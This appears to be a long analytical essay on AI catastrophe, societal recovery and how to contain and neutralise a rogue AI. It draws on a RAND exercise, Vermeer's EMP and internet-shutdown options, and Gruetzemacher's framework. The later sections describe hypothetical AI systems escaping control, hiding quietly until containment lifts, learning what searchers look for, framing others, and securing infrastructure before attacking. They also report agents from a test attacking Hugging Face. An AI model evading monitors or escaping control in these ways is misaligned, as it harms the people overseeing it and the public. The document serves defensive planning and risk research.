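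This is a reason to think that the 2022 estimates of AI risk are too low, especially the superforecasters'. In the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey had given extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 0.225%. In the survey, they gave extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, assuming that AI able to substitute fully for human labour would arrive by 2070. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. Some of the difference comes from the wording, because the survey question asked about extinction without specifying the cause.

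The effect on the ratio is less clear, since faster progress should also make survivable catastrophes more likely. Alexander noted that between the summer of 2022 and 2023, Metaculus's estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15%. He calculated that the same proportional rise would take the superforecasters' catastrophe estimate to about 5%. If their extinction estimate rose by the same factor, it would be just under 1%, and the ratio would still be 18%.

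There is some reason to expect the ratio to rise. If forecasters gave low ratios for 2030 and 2050 because they pictured weaker systems, stronger systems arriving early should bring the higher ratios forward. But that assumes the forecasters were right about how danger grows as systems become more capable, which none of the resolved questions tested. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results so far are little help in choosing between the superforecasters' ratio and the experts'.

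## How well can societies recover once a disaster is over?

If a disaster killed nine people in ten and then stopped, humanity would very probably survive. Industry would probably return too, though it might take centuries, and there is little evidence about what kind of government survivors would have. This assumes that the disaster is over, for example because a pandemic has died out or engineers have removed every copy of the AI system. Recovery would be much harder if survivors still faced a hostile AI.

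### Past recoveries

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and perhaps a tenth of the world's population. The video channel A Happier World gives these figures in a script on collapse that summarises a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by the philosopher William MacAskill. Europe took two centuries to regain its earlier population, but its economy and technology suffered little lasting damage. The plague left fields and tools intact, and some historians argue that survivors ended up with as much as twice the resources they had before. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has studied recovery from collapse, notes that the economic historian Gregory Clark disputes this and found that the gains disappeared within a century.

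The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 killed about 140,000 people and at least partly destroyed 90% of the buildings. Within days a bank had reopened, some trains were running and the water pumps were working. The population was back to its earlier level within ten years. Rome recovered much more slowly. Its population, once more than a million, declined sharply in the fifth century and did not pass its old peak until the 1930s.

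Some of this difference probably comes from how much outside support each city still had. People elsewhere in Japan could send Hiroshima food, materials and engineers. The Western Roman Empire collapsed a few decades after Rome's decline, so no larger system remained to supply a city of a million people.

None of these disasters ended industrial civilisation worldwide. Ancient Rome and medieval Europe had no modern industry. The Second World War destroyed much industry, but factories in other countries, above all in the United States, kept running. According to A Happier World, no known collapse has killed more than a fifth of the world's population.

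Food supplies have never faced a comparable test either. ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after catastrophes, reports that shocks of more than 5% to a continent's food production happen every 1.8 years on average. Shocks that large to global food production are rare, at one in 63 years.

Scholars don't always agree that a society collapsed. An article from University College Cork describes a dispute about what happened to the Maya after about 800 CE. Some researchers cite the loss of population as evidence of collapse, while others think that only a class of warring kings fell and that Maya society adapted.

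### Would enough people survive?

In a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez estimated the risk of extinction after three hypothetical disasters. Rodriguez asked whether humanity would die out within about a generation if the world's food, water, power and government systems all failed.

| People killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
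| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only if the initial disaster leaves somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people alive.

Rodriguez's argument relies heavily on a "grace period", in which survivors live on what is already in shops, warehouses and pharmacies while they learn to farm. With 4 billion survivors, these supplies would last only several months to a year. She expects armed groups to fight over them until 10 to 100 million people remain, for whom the supplies might last between a year and a decade. The collapse would therefore kill at least 97% of the people who had survived the disaster itself. She doubts that systems would fail everywhere if half the population died, but her confidence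 that humanity would survive is compatible with enormous suffering.

Humanity is hard to wipe out partly because survivors would live in many separate groups. If there are n groups and each has a probability q of dying out, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{extinction}) = q^n$$

Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The probability that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance for each, the probability rises to 45%. But Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group of 100,000 would be so likely to die out.

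The weak point, as she acknowledges, is the assumption that the groups' chances of survival are independent. A drought or a contaminated well affects one region, but a new pathogen could reach all of them. If there were a 5% chance of something that killed every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% no matter how many groups there were.

Even if many people survived, too few might know how to live without modern supplies. Rodriguez discusses the Franklin Expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped explorers became stranded in the Arctic and died where the Inuit had lived for millennia. Most city dwellers would be similarly helpless without shops. However, she estimates that 1 to 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, and a group of 100 to 1,000 people could in principle be enough for a population to recover.

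The evidence therefore supports high confidence that humanity would survive a disaster that killed half or even 90% of people, and less confidence if it killed 99.99%. Rodriguez spent only 5 to 10 hours researching whether people could live without modern systems after a 50% loss, and an hour or two on whether conflict would kill the remaining survivors. Her conclusion that humanity would survive could be right even if she made large errors, because so few people need to survive, but her estimates of how many would survive are much less reliable.

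### Food after the power goes out

A disaster can ruin harvests without damaging farmland, because modern yields depend on machinery, fertilisers and pesticides (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, 2024). Widespread damage to electricity grids would interrupt the supply of all three. ALLFED estimates that a total collapse of industrial output could reduce staple food production by up to 48%. Possible causes of such a collapse include coordinated cyberattacks and a pandemic that makes workers afraid to go to work, and AI could contribute to either.

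Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled how such a disaster would affect trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice, which provide about 60% of the world's calories. They used Moersdorf and colleagues' yield estimates for the years after stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides run out, and reduced each country's exports to every customer by the same percentage as its yields fell.

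In this model, the loss of infrastructure causes most countries to lose between a quarter and half of their food imports. Jehn and colleagues compared this with a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that puts enough soot into the atmosphere to darken and cool the planet. After that war, most countries lose at least half their food imports, because the cold hits the main exporters especially hard. The loss of infrastructure would therefore disrupt trade less than the war would, but a country that imports much of its food would still be in serious trouble.

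Governments could make the shortage worse by withholding exports. Suppose a country grows 100 million tonnes of grain, eats 80 million and exports the rest. After a 30% loss it has 70 million tonnes. In the model, it would export 14 million and keep 56 million. A real government would probably keep all 70 million, which is still less than its people normally eat, and its customers would get nothing. The model also leaves out broken ports and payment systems. On the other hand, it assumes importers can't find new suppliers, and some surely would.

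Emergency food might offset part of the loss. In *Feeding Everyone* (2015), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce looked for ways to feed everyone after disasters that kill crops or block the sun. Several experts, including Denkenberger, ALLFED's director, told Rodriguez they did not expect humanity to fall below a viable population even if much of the sunlight were blocked.

More recently, *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considered whether the United States could scale up food production without outdoor plants or imports before its existing supplies ran out. The author deliberately assumed a disaster that damages agriculture but not people or infrastructure. After an attack on the power grid, survivors would instead have healthy fields but no working factories. A disaster that ruined both would be harder to survive than either line of research suggests, because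 producing emergency food at scale requires industry.

The research has also had little practical effect. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), which sets out a framework for responding to AI systems that have escaped control, reports that no state has used this research to increase its resilience.

### Would industry return?

The time needed to rebuild industry would depend on how much survivors had lost. Jehn (2024) divides the original rise of civilisation into three transitions: from hunting and gathering to early farming, from early farming to pre-industrial society, and from pre-industrial to industrial society. A society that lost its power stations but kept its farms and towns would have to repeat only the last transition.

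After many disasters, societies wouldn't have to rebuild industry from nothing. Rodriguez expects that if half of humanity died but roads, buildings and power lines were intact, at least some regions would keep their food, water and power systems running. The experts she consulted mostly agreed, though one told her that some specialists expect the economy to collapse once 40% of people are dead or not working. She could not find a written source for that figure. After an AI-assisted pandemic that killed 10% of humanity, industry would probably shrink and then recover without disappearing.

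According to A Happier World's summary, MacAskill argues that if a disaster killed 99% of people, the 80 million left would be far better off than the people of 2500 BC, when the world's population was about the same. The survivors would have buildings, libraries and machines to take apart and copy. Some would know how to farm, and a few would probably be engineers or chemists. He expects industry to return, perhaps after centuries.

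Rodriguez also tried to estimate how long industry would take to return if survivors fell back to hunting and gathering. She wrote her draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, with a warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. Farming began independently in several parts of the world once the climate had stabilised, so she expects it to return within years. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, which makes it hard to tell whether it was likely or a fluke. Her best guess is that industry would take 10,000 years on average to follow farming if history ran again. She then estimates how much faster survivors could rebuild industry using what we leave behind.

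| What survivors inherit | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| A population that can grow quickly | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these together | 2.7 to 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives a recovery time of roughly 100 to 3,700 years. Most of the speedup comes from institutions and values, and Rodriguez calls her view of those very speculative. If they didn't help, the combined effect would be a factor of 0.54 to 9, and industry would take 1,100 to 18,400 years to return, so losing institutions could delay recovery more than losing machines.

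She also puts the chance of eventually recovering technological civilisation at 97% to 99.99%. That range assumes recovery fails only if a natural disaster kills everyone first. It leaves out the possibility of a second human-made disaster or of society never industrialising again, so it is too high as an overall estimate. Rodriguez now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote the draft, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

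Coal is another worry. According to the script based on MacAskill's chapter, easily accessible coal is disappearing, and 80 million people would find it extremely hard to industrialise without it. Rodriguez is less concerned. She points to the North Antelope Rochelle Mine, a surface mine in the United States that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what Great Britain produced in 1850. Survivors wouldn't need deep shafts to reach its coal, but they couldn't dig it at that rate without modern machinery. Charcoal, wind and water could replace some coal, although a traditional windmill fitted with a generator produces only slightly more energy in a year than one European uses. Rodriguez thinks there is enough fuel to rebuild once or even a few times, but she is much less sure there is enough to rebuild many times.

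Books would help a lot, though less with skills that people learn by practice. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in very dry countries that would be unlikely to take part in a nuclear war, and paper can last for centuries there. But people forgot how to build with concrete and didn't relearn it until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers and a small population has few exceptional pupils to make up for it.

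The speed of recovery matters partly because practical knowledge can be lost as people die. If engineers restart a power station within twenty years, some of the people who used to run it can teach the next crew. After eighty years, nearly all of them will be dead. A slow recovery also leaves more time for something else to go wrong. If the chance of another collapse is 0.1% a year, a century-long recovery has about a 10% chance of being interrupted, compared with 63% for a thousand-year recovery. Gruetzemacher cites *Existential Resilience*, a 2024 conference poster by Pilditch, Cosigny and himself, for the claim that faster recovery reduces existential risk. Stored food and spare parts for power grids could therefore affect the long-term future as well as the number of deaths in the first year.

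The evidence supports moderate confidence that industry would return after a collapse, but very little confidence about when. Confidence should be much higher for disasters that leave some industrial regions working.

### Would good government return?

Haydn Belfield, whose chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* appeared in 2023, thinks both extinction and unrecoverable collapse are unlikely, though he doesn't rule them out. In a comment on A Happier World's script, he wrote that the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's.

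Rodriguez's account of the grace period gives some reason to share his concern. If armed groups seized the food and let their rivals starve, those groups would be the strongest organisations left, and many new governments might grow out of them. Sociologists have found that people usually cooperate after disasters instead of looting, but they have mostly studied disasters in which victims could expect help to arrive.

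Rodriguez also argues that institutions can last for centuries, even when technology changes completely. This is encouraging only if the institutions that last are good ones. Dictatorships can run power stations and teach chemistry, so the return of industry would be little evidence that people were free. Gruetzemacher argues that a recovery would be inadequate if it restored infrastructure but concentrated power.

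Less severe disasters would leave most governments in place, but they could still change how people are governed. A government that took control of food, travel and communications during an AI disaster might keep those powers afterwards.

We should have little confidence that good government would return. Rodriguez attempts a numerical estimate for the return of industry, but neither she nor Belfield's comment offers one for the return of good government. Japan and West Germany had much better governments after the Second World War than during it, but foreign powers had defeated and occupied them and helped set up the new governments. After a global collapse, there might be no country able to do the same.

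## Can society recover while the AI that caused the disaster is still active?

Survivors could probably rebuild a good deal while the AI that caused a disaster still existed, as long as they had stopped it from acting freely. They couldn't safely return to normal until they had removed it or replaced the equipment it might be running on. If it could still act freely, recovery estimates based on disasters that have ended would be far too optimistic.

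### Disasters that end and opponents that adapt

A hostile AI system that was still active could follow engineers' progress in repairing a power station and attack the station on the day it reopened. Earthquakes don't respond to recovery work in this way. An earthquake does most of its damage within minutes, and although aftershocks can continue for months, repairs don't make them more likely.

Diseases fall between these extremes because they adapt without observing or planning. Drugs kill the most vulnerable bacteria first, so a tuberculosis patient who stops treatment early can relapse, sometimes with bacteria that the drugs no longer kill. People can still eliminate a disease completely, as they did with smallpox. Its last natural case occurred in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, after health workers had searched for two years for further cases.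 They could trust the result because smallpox has no animal host and causes an obvious rash, whereas an AI system that stayed quiet might show no such sign.

Malware is closer to an opponent, because its creators can watch the defenders and respond. The computer worm Conficker began spreading in 2008. Its creators released new versions to get around the defenders' countermeasures, and security companies were still finding the worm on computers a decade later. The standard advice, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is to contain the malware, eradicate it and only then restore normal service.

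People can make repairs during a war, even while the enemy observes and plans. Since Russia began a campaign of attacks on Ukraine's power grid in October 2022, Ukrainian engineers have repeatedly restored electricity, although Russia has often hit the same sites again. The engineers have had spare parts from abroad, which might not be available after a global disaster. Wars also usually involve governments that can agree to stop fighting.

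Insurgents are harder to make peace with because they can hide among civilians and wait. By 2010, American forces, the Iraqi government and local tribes had badly weakened al-Qaeda in Iraq. American troops left at the end of 2011, and in 2014 the group's successor, Islamic State, captured Mosul. The threat had persisted through a few quieter years. The withdrawal was only one possible cause of the group's resurgence, since the war in Syria and the Iraqi government's treatment of Sunnis also helped it.

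An AI system could combine several of these difficulties. It might spread like malware, plan like an enemy government and hide like an insurgent group. There might also be no leader who could surrender for every copy.

### Gruetzemacher's framework

In a May 2026 framework, Gruetzemacher divides the response to an out-of-control AI into containment, neutralisation and recovery. Containment stops the AI from spreading or acting freely, and neutralisation removes the threat so that people can safely lift the containment. Recovery must then repair the damage from both the AI and the containment.

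Gruetzemacher takes his definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The definition covers general-purpose AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is either "extremely costly or impossible". If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless and only earlier preparation could have helped. Not all of these impossible cases would end in extinction, but Gruetzemacher expects them to be permanent, with outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. Sub-existential catastrophes therefore fall among the cases where regaining control is extremely costly but still possible.

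Within that group, he separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, no system is trying to escape human control. For example, many AI systems might drain the money from a financial market by reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene. People can end the trouble by disconnecting the systems from one another. He recommends circuit breakers for this, automatic cut-offs like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too quickly. People can install them in advance and reset them easily.

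For adversarial cases, in which an AI system works against the response to the disaster, Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, an idea he borrows from Cold War nuclear strategy. Officials would authorise each step separately and keep it in force until they had verified that the threat was gone.

He then sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure people have to restrict:

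| Class | Infrastructure affected | Measures against an adversary | Measures for an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, compulsory human checks |
| 1 | Data centres, networks and robots on a larger scale | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a joint international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks |
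| 2 | Critical infrastructure, including power and production | Widespread shutdown, despite catastrophic harm to people | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 needed no more than a class 0 response, and regaining control was probably too easy for the incident to meet Gruetzemacher's definition. He expects a sudden jump from class 0 to class 1, because an AI that can't be contained within one data centre has probably spread so widely that shutting down two or three more would rarely be enough. A class 2 response would probably interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, and he would reserve it for when humanity is about to lose control altogether.

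The right response also depends on how capable the AI is and how deeply it is embedded in important systems. The worst case is an AI that is both capable and deeply embedded. A very capable AI that has only just escaped may still depend on computers that people can identify, so a limited shutdown could work if done quickly. A large number of simple AI agents spread across many devices would be less dangerous individually but much harder to remove.

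The framework works less well for gradual loss of control, which Gruetzemacher classifies as accidental. He describes people slowly losing skills and oversight as they come to depend on AI. Circuit breakers respond to sudden changes, so a change that takes twenty years might never trip one. He acknowledges that the distinction between circuit breakers and escalating measures needs more work. He leaves out detection and verification, which would have to come before any of these responses.

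### Who is attacking?

A government can't choose a response until it has some idea who or what is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. Participants played senior US national security officials advising the president.

The exercise begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills twenty-six people in Los Angeles and causes disruptions across the country, and reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world. Nobody knows who is behind them. A week later in the story, participants learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

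In the first half, participants' advice depended on whom they suspected:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

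The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. A wrong guess could therefore start a war with a country whose help the United States needed, while the AI continued to spread. The 26 deaths are below even the 50-death threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so a crisis could reach this point long before it met most definitions of a catastrophe.

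Attribution can also be slow in practice. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to identify agents from its own test as the probable attackers. An AI that tried to frame someone else could be harder to identify.

Participants found measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that attackers might have compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could carry out such a large shutdown, because they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and private companies, some of them foreign, made and ran many of the machines.

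Once participants knew they were facing a rogue AI, they wanted secure communications, backups for essential services, and a private channel to the Chinese government that was already in place. They also wanted to understand the AI's motives, because it never communicated with them. They disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others worried that people would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Smith and colleagues report that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had spread so far.

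That last judgement is weak evidence about real disasters, since the organisers had written the AI's spread into the story. The organisers also told participants who the attacker was after a week, so the exercise didn't test whether investigators could have worked this out. Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33 of the 50 places across the four runs, and current or former government officials filled the rest. The finding about attribution is more convincing because it depends less on what this AI could do. Any serious attack with an unknown source would leave a government choosing between incompatible responses.

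### Three drastic options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about a rogue AI that had spread around the world. The scenario assumes that the AI threatens humanity on a large scale and can keep running without human maintenance. The paper considers an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI designed to counter the rogue one.

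The United States would create the electromagnetic pulse by detonating nuclear warheads high above the Earth. The pulses could damage computers, communications and power grids over a wide area. But strong pulses cover a fairly small area, so Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody can know how much equipment the pulses would destroy without trying it. Buildings weaken the pulses, and large data centres may protect their computers well.

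The power grid would probably suffer more than the data centres. This could deprive the AI of electricity, but it would do the same to hospitals, waterworks and the people trying to fight the AI. If the AI had protected robots or backups, the pulses could leave humanity worse off. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

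An internet shutdown would be less violent, though still very harmful, because banks, emergency services and industrial control systems depend on the internet. It would also be very difficult, since engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Stopping the routing of traffic between networks.** This would require control of nearly all the largest network companies at once, and many of them are outside the United States.
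- **Disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses.** This may be easier, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its top level have their headquarters in the United States. But many computers keep their own copies of the directory, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Physically disconnecting the network.** There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, besides satellites and private connections. Vermeer thinks nobody could disconnect them all quickly enough.

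A partial shutdown could still slow the AI down by making it harder for copies to spread or coordinate. However, it would not remove existing copies, and people would have to organise their removal without the internet.

The counter-AI option could be either a program that spreads from computer to computer and uses up processing power so that the rogue AI has less, or an AI system that hunts for copies of the rogue AI and deletes them. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative. A hunting AI might need as much independence as its target to keep up with it, and people could then lose control of the hunter too. But it would have an important advantage in computing power, because the defenders could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered devices.

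Gruetzemacher thinks such tools would be more useful for neutralisation than for containment, because they don't quickly cut the AI off from the electricity and computers it needs. But if people contain the AI by shutting down data centres, they also lose the computing power that gives a hunting AI its advantage. To avoid this, they would need to keep some trusted data centres running separately and be confident that the rogue AI wasn't in them.

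Vermeer says the options could be layered, starting with counter-AI, then an internet shutdown, with an electromagnetic pulse as the last resort, but he doubts that even this would be enough. He concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention especially important, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis.

These conclusions apply to a very severe case. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, and any plan that needed long negotiations with other countries. The result could be very different with a less capable AI or better prepared governments. The RAND exercise, Vermeer's study and Gruetzemacher's framework are also not independent assessments, because Vermeer helped write the report on the exercise, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's study and built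 on it.

### Restoring normal service

Even if containment stops the attacks, the AI may still exist, inactive or running somewhere it can do little harm. If people then restore the power and reconnect the networks, the AI can use them again. Gruetzemacher expects the threat to return at nearly its original strength, so he puts neutralisation before the end of containment.

People would be under great pressure to lift containment sooner. Every week without networks or electricity would do more damage, and the absence of attacks would make the shutdown look unnecessary. But an AI with any ability to plan would have good reason to stay quiet until the shutdown ended, so although a quiet month is good evidence that an accidental failure is over, it is much weaker evidence that an adversary is gone.

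A simple model shows how much a reliable search is worth. Before each attempt to restore normal service, people search for surviving copies of the AI, and each search has a probability q of missing something. If it does, the attacks resume and people have to contain the AI again. Assume for now that each attempt is independent of the others. The expected number of attempts, including the one that succeeds, is

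$$\frac{1}{1-q}$$

If q is 0.8, people need five attempts on average. If q is 0.2, they need only 1.25.

Now suppose that a one-week search has a q of 0.8 and a four-week search has a q of 0.2. Both approaches take an average of five weeks of searching, either as five one-week searches or as 1.25 four-week searches. But the short searches release the AI four times on average, compared with 0.25 times for the long ones. The longer search is therefore much better in this example if people can survive four straight weeks of shutdown. If food or medicine would run out after two weeks, they might have to risk a shorter search. Stored supplies therefore help people neutralise the AI as well as survive, because they allow longer searches.

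The assumption of independence is too optimistic, partly because repeating a search with the same method won't find a copy that the method can't detect. The copies that survive the first search will also tend to be the ones the method is worst at finding, just as the bacteria that survive a drug tend to be the resistant ones.

Recovery is also harder if the AI can learn. Gruetzemacher points out that an AI that returned after containment would know why its earlier attempt had failed. It might also have learned what the searchers looked for and how officials decided it was safe to reconnect.

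Suppose the first search has a 50% chance of success and each failure halves the chance for the next one, to 25%, then 12.5% and so on. There is then a 29% probability that people never succeed, however many times they try. If the chance had stayed at 50%, they would have been certain to succeed eventually and would have needed two attempts on average.

People can learn from failed attempts too. If q, the chance that an attempt fails, starts at 0.8 but halves after every failure, they need about 2.2 attempts on average, instead of the five they would need if q stayed at 0.8. Each attempt gives information to both people and the AI, so the outcome depends on which side learns faster.

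Society could reduce the danger without finding every copy of the AI. Computers could restart in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers examined them. People could also replace suspect computers and network equipment entirely, which Gruetzemacher thinks would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone. He doubts that anyone would accept the cost unless the disaster had come close to being existential. Replacement would also require factories that the AI had not compromised.

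Survivors could also leave some of the containment in place indefinitely. Gruetzemacher suggests that people might restore electricity while keeping networks and personal devices disconnected. A society could recover a long way this way, since people ran factories, hospitals and elected governments before the internet. But they had paper records and staff who knew how to use them, so switching back would be slow and probably deadly in places. Still, survivors who could feed themselves, rebuild and choose their own governments would have regained much of what a catastrophe can take away, even with the AI still in storage somewhere.

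### What the AI would still need

The main reason for hope is that AI systems depend on physical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and power, and thinks an AI would need all five to operate worldwide. It might survive in one region with fewer. If people still control a power station, they can switch it off even if the AI is cleverer than they are.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that even a superintelligence would be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Security engineers could use these limits to close off the attacks most certain to succeed, so that the AI would have to rely on riskier methods, such as persuading people to help it. Gruetzemacher gives two examples of possible safeguards of this kind. Robots could have hardware that stops them from working unless they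 regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment under human control. Power stations could have physical shutdown controls that no one could override through a computer network.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum response to their work, points out that such defences, if they succeeded, would also protect people from a rogue state or company that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. Making AI obedient would not provide that protection. This is a good reason to try, but it also shows how strong the claim is, because the defences would have to hold against almost anyone with a superintelligence, whatever its goals.

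A failed attack also exposes the AI. People who had dismissed the danger would have evidence of it, and governments would have a common enemy. But this helps only if investigators identify the attacker, which was the difficulty in the RAND exercise. Other AI systems could help with the investigation and the defence. Some participants in every run of the exercise thought that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI. However, defenders would have to be sure of their own systems, and a copy of the model that attacked them would be hard to trust.

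The standard reply, in line with Yudkowsky and Soares's view of superintelligence, is that a sufficiently capable AI would deal with all of these limits before attacking. It would secure its own electricity, chips and robots, and it would compromise or surpass the AI systems that might defend us. Vermeer's scenario partly makes the same assumption, because his rogue AI no longer needs human maintainers.

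Preparations on this scale might be hard to hide, because chip factories and power stations take years to build and need land, materials and workers, but the AI might not have to hide them. Companies already have commercial reasons to build automated factories and let AI systems run them, so people could remove the limits themselves without suspecting anything. Ordinary business decisions in the years before an attack would then partly determine whether the AI still depended on people.

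The reply is strongest when the AI can wait for years without anyone discovering its goals. An AI that attacked early, because it misjudged its chances or expected its developers to replace it, would still need power stations and data centres that people could shut down. Such an AI would also be more likely to leave survivors, so people could have a realistic chance of containing the AI that caused a survivable disaster, even if they would have no such chance against a superintelligence.

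## How could a disaster that people survive lead to a permanent one?

A disaster that people survive could still make a permanent one more likely. Survivors might go to war, fail to rebuild, or give emergency powers to a government that never gives them up. Another disaster might strike while they were weak, or they might rush to build more powerful AI with weaker safeguards. Most of the evidence for these routes concerns their early steps, and the step at which a loss becomes permanent is usually the hardest to establish.

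The routes matter most when recovery from a disaster is likely but not certain. A disaster that left humanity with very little chance of recovery would already be existential under Greaves's expected-value definition.

### Existential risk factors

Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for a condition that raises the probability of existential catastrophe without being one itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) explain in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that the term also covers conditions that make people less able to respond to such a catastrophe. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war itself, but the countries fighting it might use nuclear or biological weapons, or fund the development of something worse.

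Ord measures a factor by how much existential risk changes as the factor varies. Let f be the level of the factor and P(X | f) the probability of existential catastrophe at that level. If f₀ is today's level and f_min is the lowest level people could achieve, the factor contributes

$$P(X \mid f_0) - P(X \mid f_{\min})$$

For a policy that changes the factor f only slightly, the more useful number is the slope, which is how much the risk falls for each small reduction in f.

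In *The Precipice*, Ord guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not fight one another. He puts the total risk at one in six, so by his figures great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points. The estimate is one philosopher's judgement, and it covers every great-power war, not just those an AI disaster might start.

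The contributions of different factors can add up to more than the total risk. For example, a catastrophe might happen only if a war makes governments hurry and a company then releases a misaligned AI. Preventing either one would prevent the catastrophe, so its whole probability counts towards each factor's contribution.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply the concept to AI that existed in 2022 or that developers had a clear path to building. Their argument doesn't depend on human-level AI or an initial disaster. Competition over AI could worsen relations between states and draw money and attention away from other dangers. Recommendation algorithms could spread false claims that lead people to refuse vaccines during a pandemic. Facial recognition could help a repressive government stay in power.

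Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw these connections as a diagram and roughly compare them. Tension between states affects five of their six sources of existential risk, while surveillance affects only one, a stable repressive regime. They tentatively conclude that relations between states deserve more research. But counting connections doesn't show how strong they are, and surveillance could still matter more if its one effect were large. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge this and call such comparisons "speculative at best".

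### Failed recovery

A collapse could become permanent in this way only if survivors lost the people, knowledge or resources they needed to rebuild, and the loss lasted. The loss would also have to happen nearly everywhere, because one region that recovered could eventually trade with the others or resettle them.

Permanence is the weakest step in the argument, because something would have to prevent recovery forever, not just delay it for a long time. That could be a climate in which farming no longer worked, or another disaster that killed the survivors.

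Rodriguez's estimates imply a 0.01% to 3% chance of never recovering, even if survivors fell back to hunting and gathering, but her range leaves out several ways recovery could fail. Most survivable disasters would do much less damage than such a collapse. If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity but left the factories standing, the chance of a permanent disaster through failure to recover alone should be far lower.

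### War between great powers

An AI disaster could start a war if a government blamed the wrong country. In RAND's exercise, participants who suspected China of the cyberattack considered it an act of war, although the attacker was a rogue AI. Governments might also fight over food or surviving chip factories. Such a war would lead to a permanent disaster only if it escalated to weapons capable of ending humanity's prospects.

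Some of that escalation faces few institutional barriers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat Ord's observation that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

Still, a great-power war would probably not cause a permanent loss. Humanity recovered from both world wars. The median forecasts in the 2022 tournament imply that even among nuclear wars that kill more than a tenth of humanity, only about 2% (superforecasters) to 7% (nuclear experts) would end in extinction, though others could end in unrecoverable collapse.

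The existential risk added by this route depends on several probabilities multiplied together. As an invented example, suppose an AI catastrophe raised the chance of a great-power war from 20% to 30%, and such a war raised existential risk by 5 percentage points. The catastrophe would then add 0.5 percentage points of existential risk through war. If the catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening, the route would add 0.05 points to today's risk. A frightening sequence of events can therefore add little to the total when each step is uncertain.

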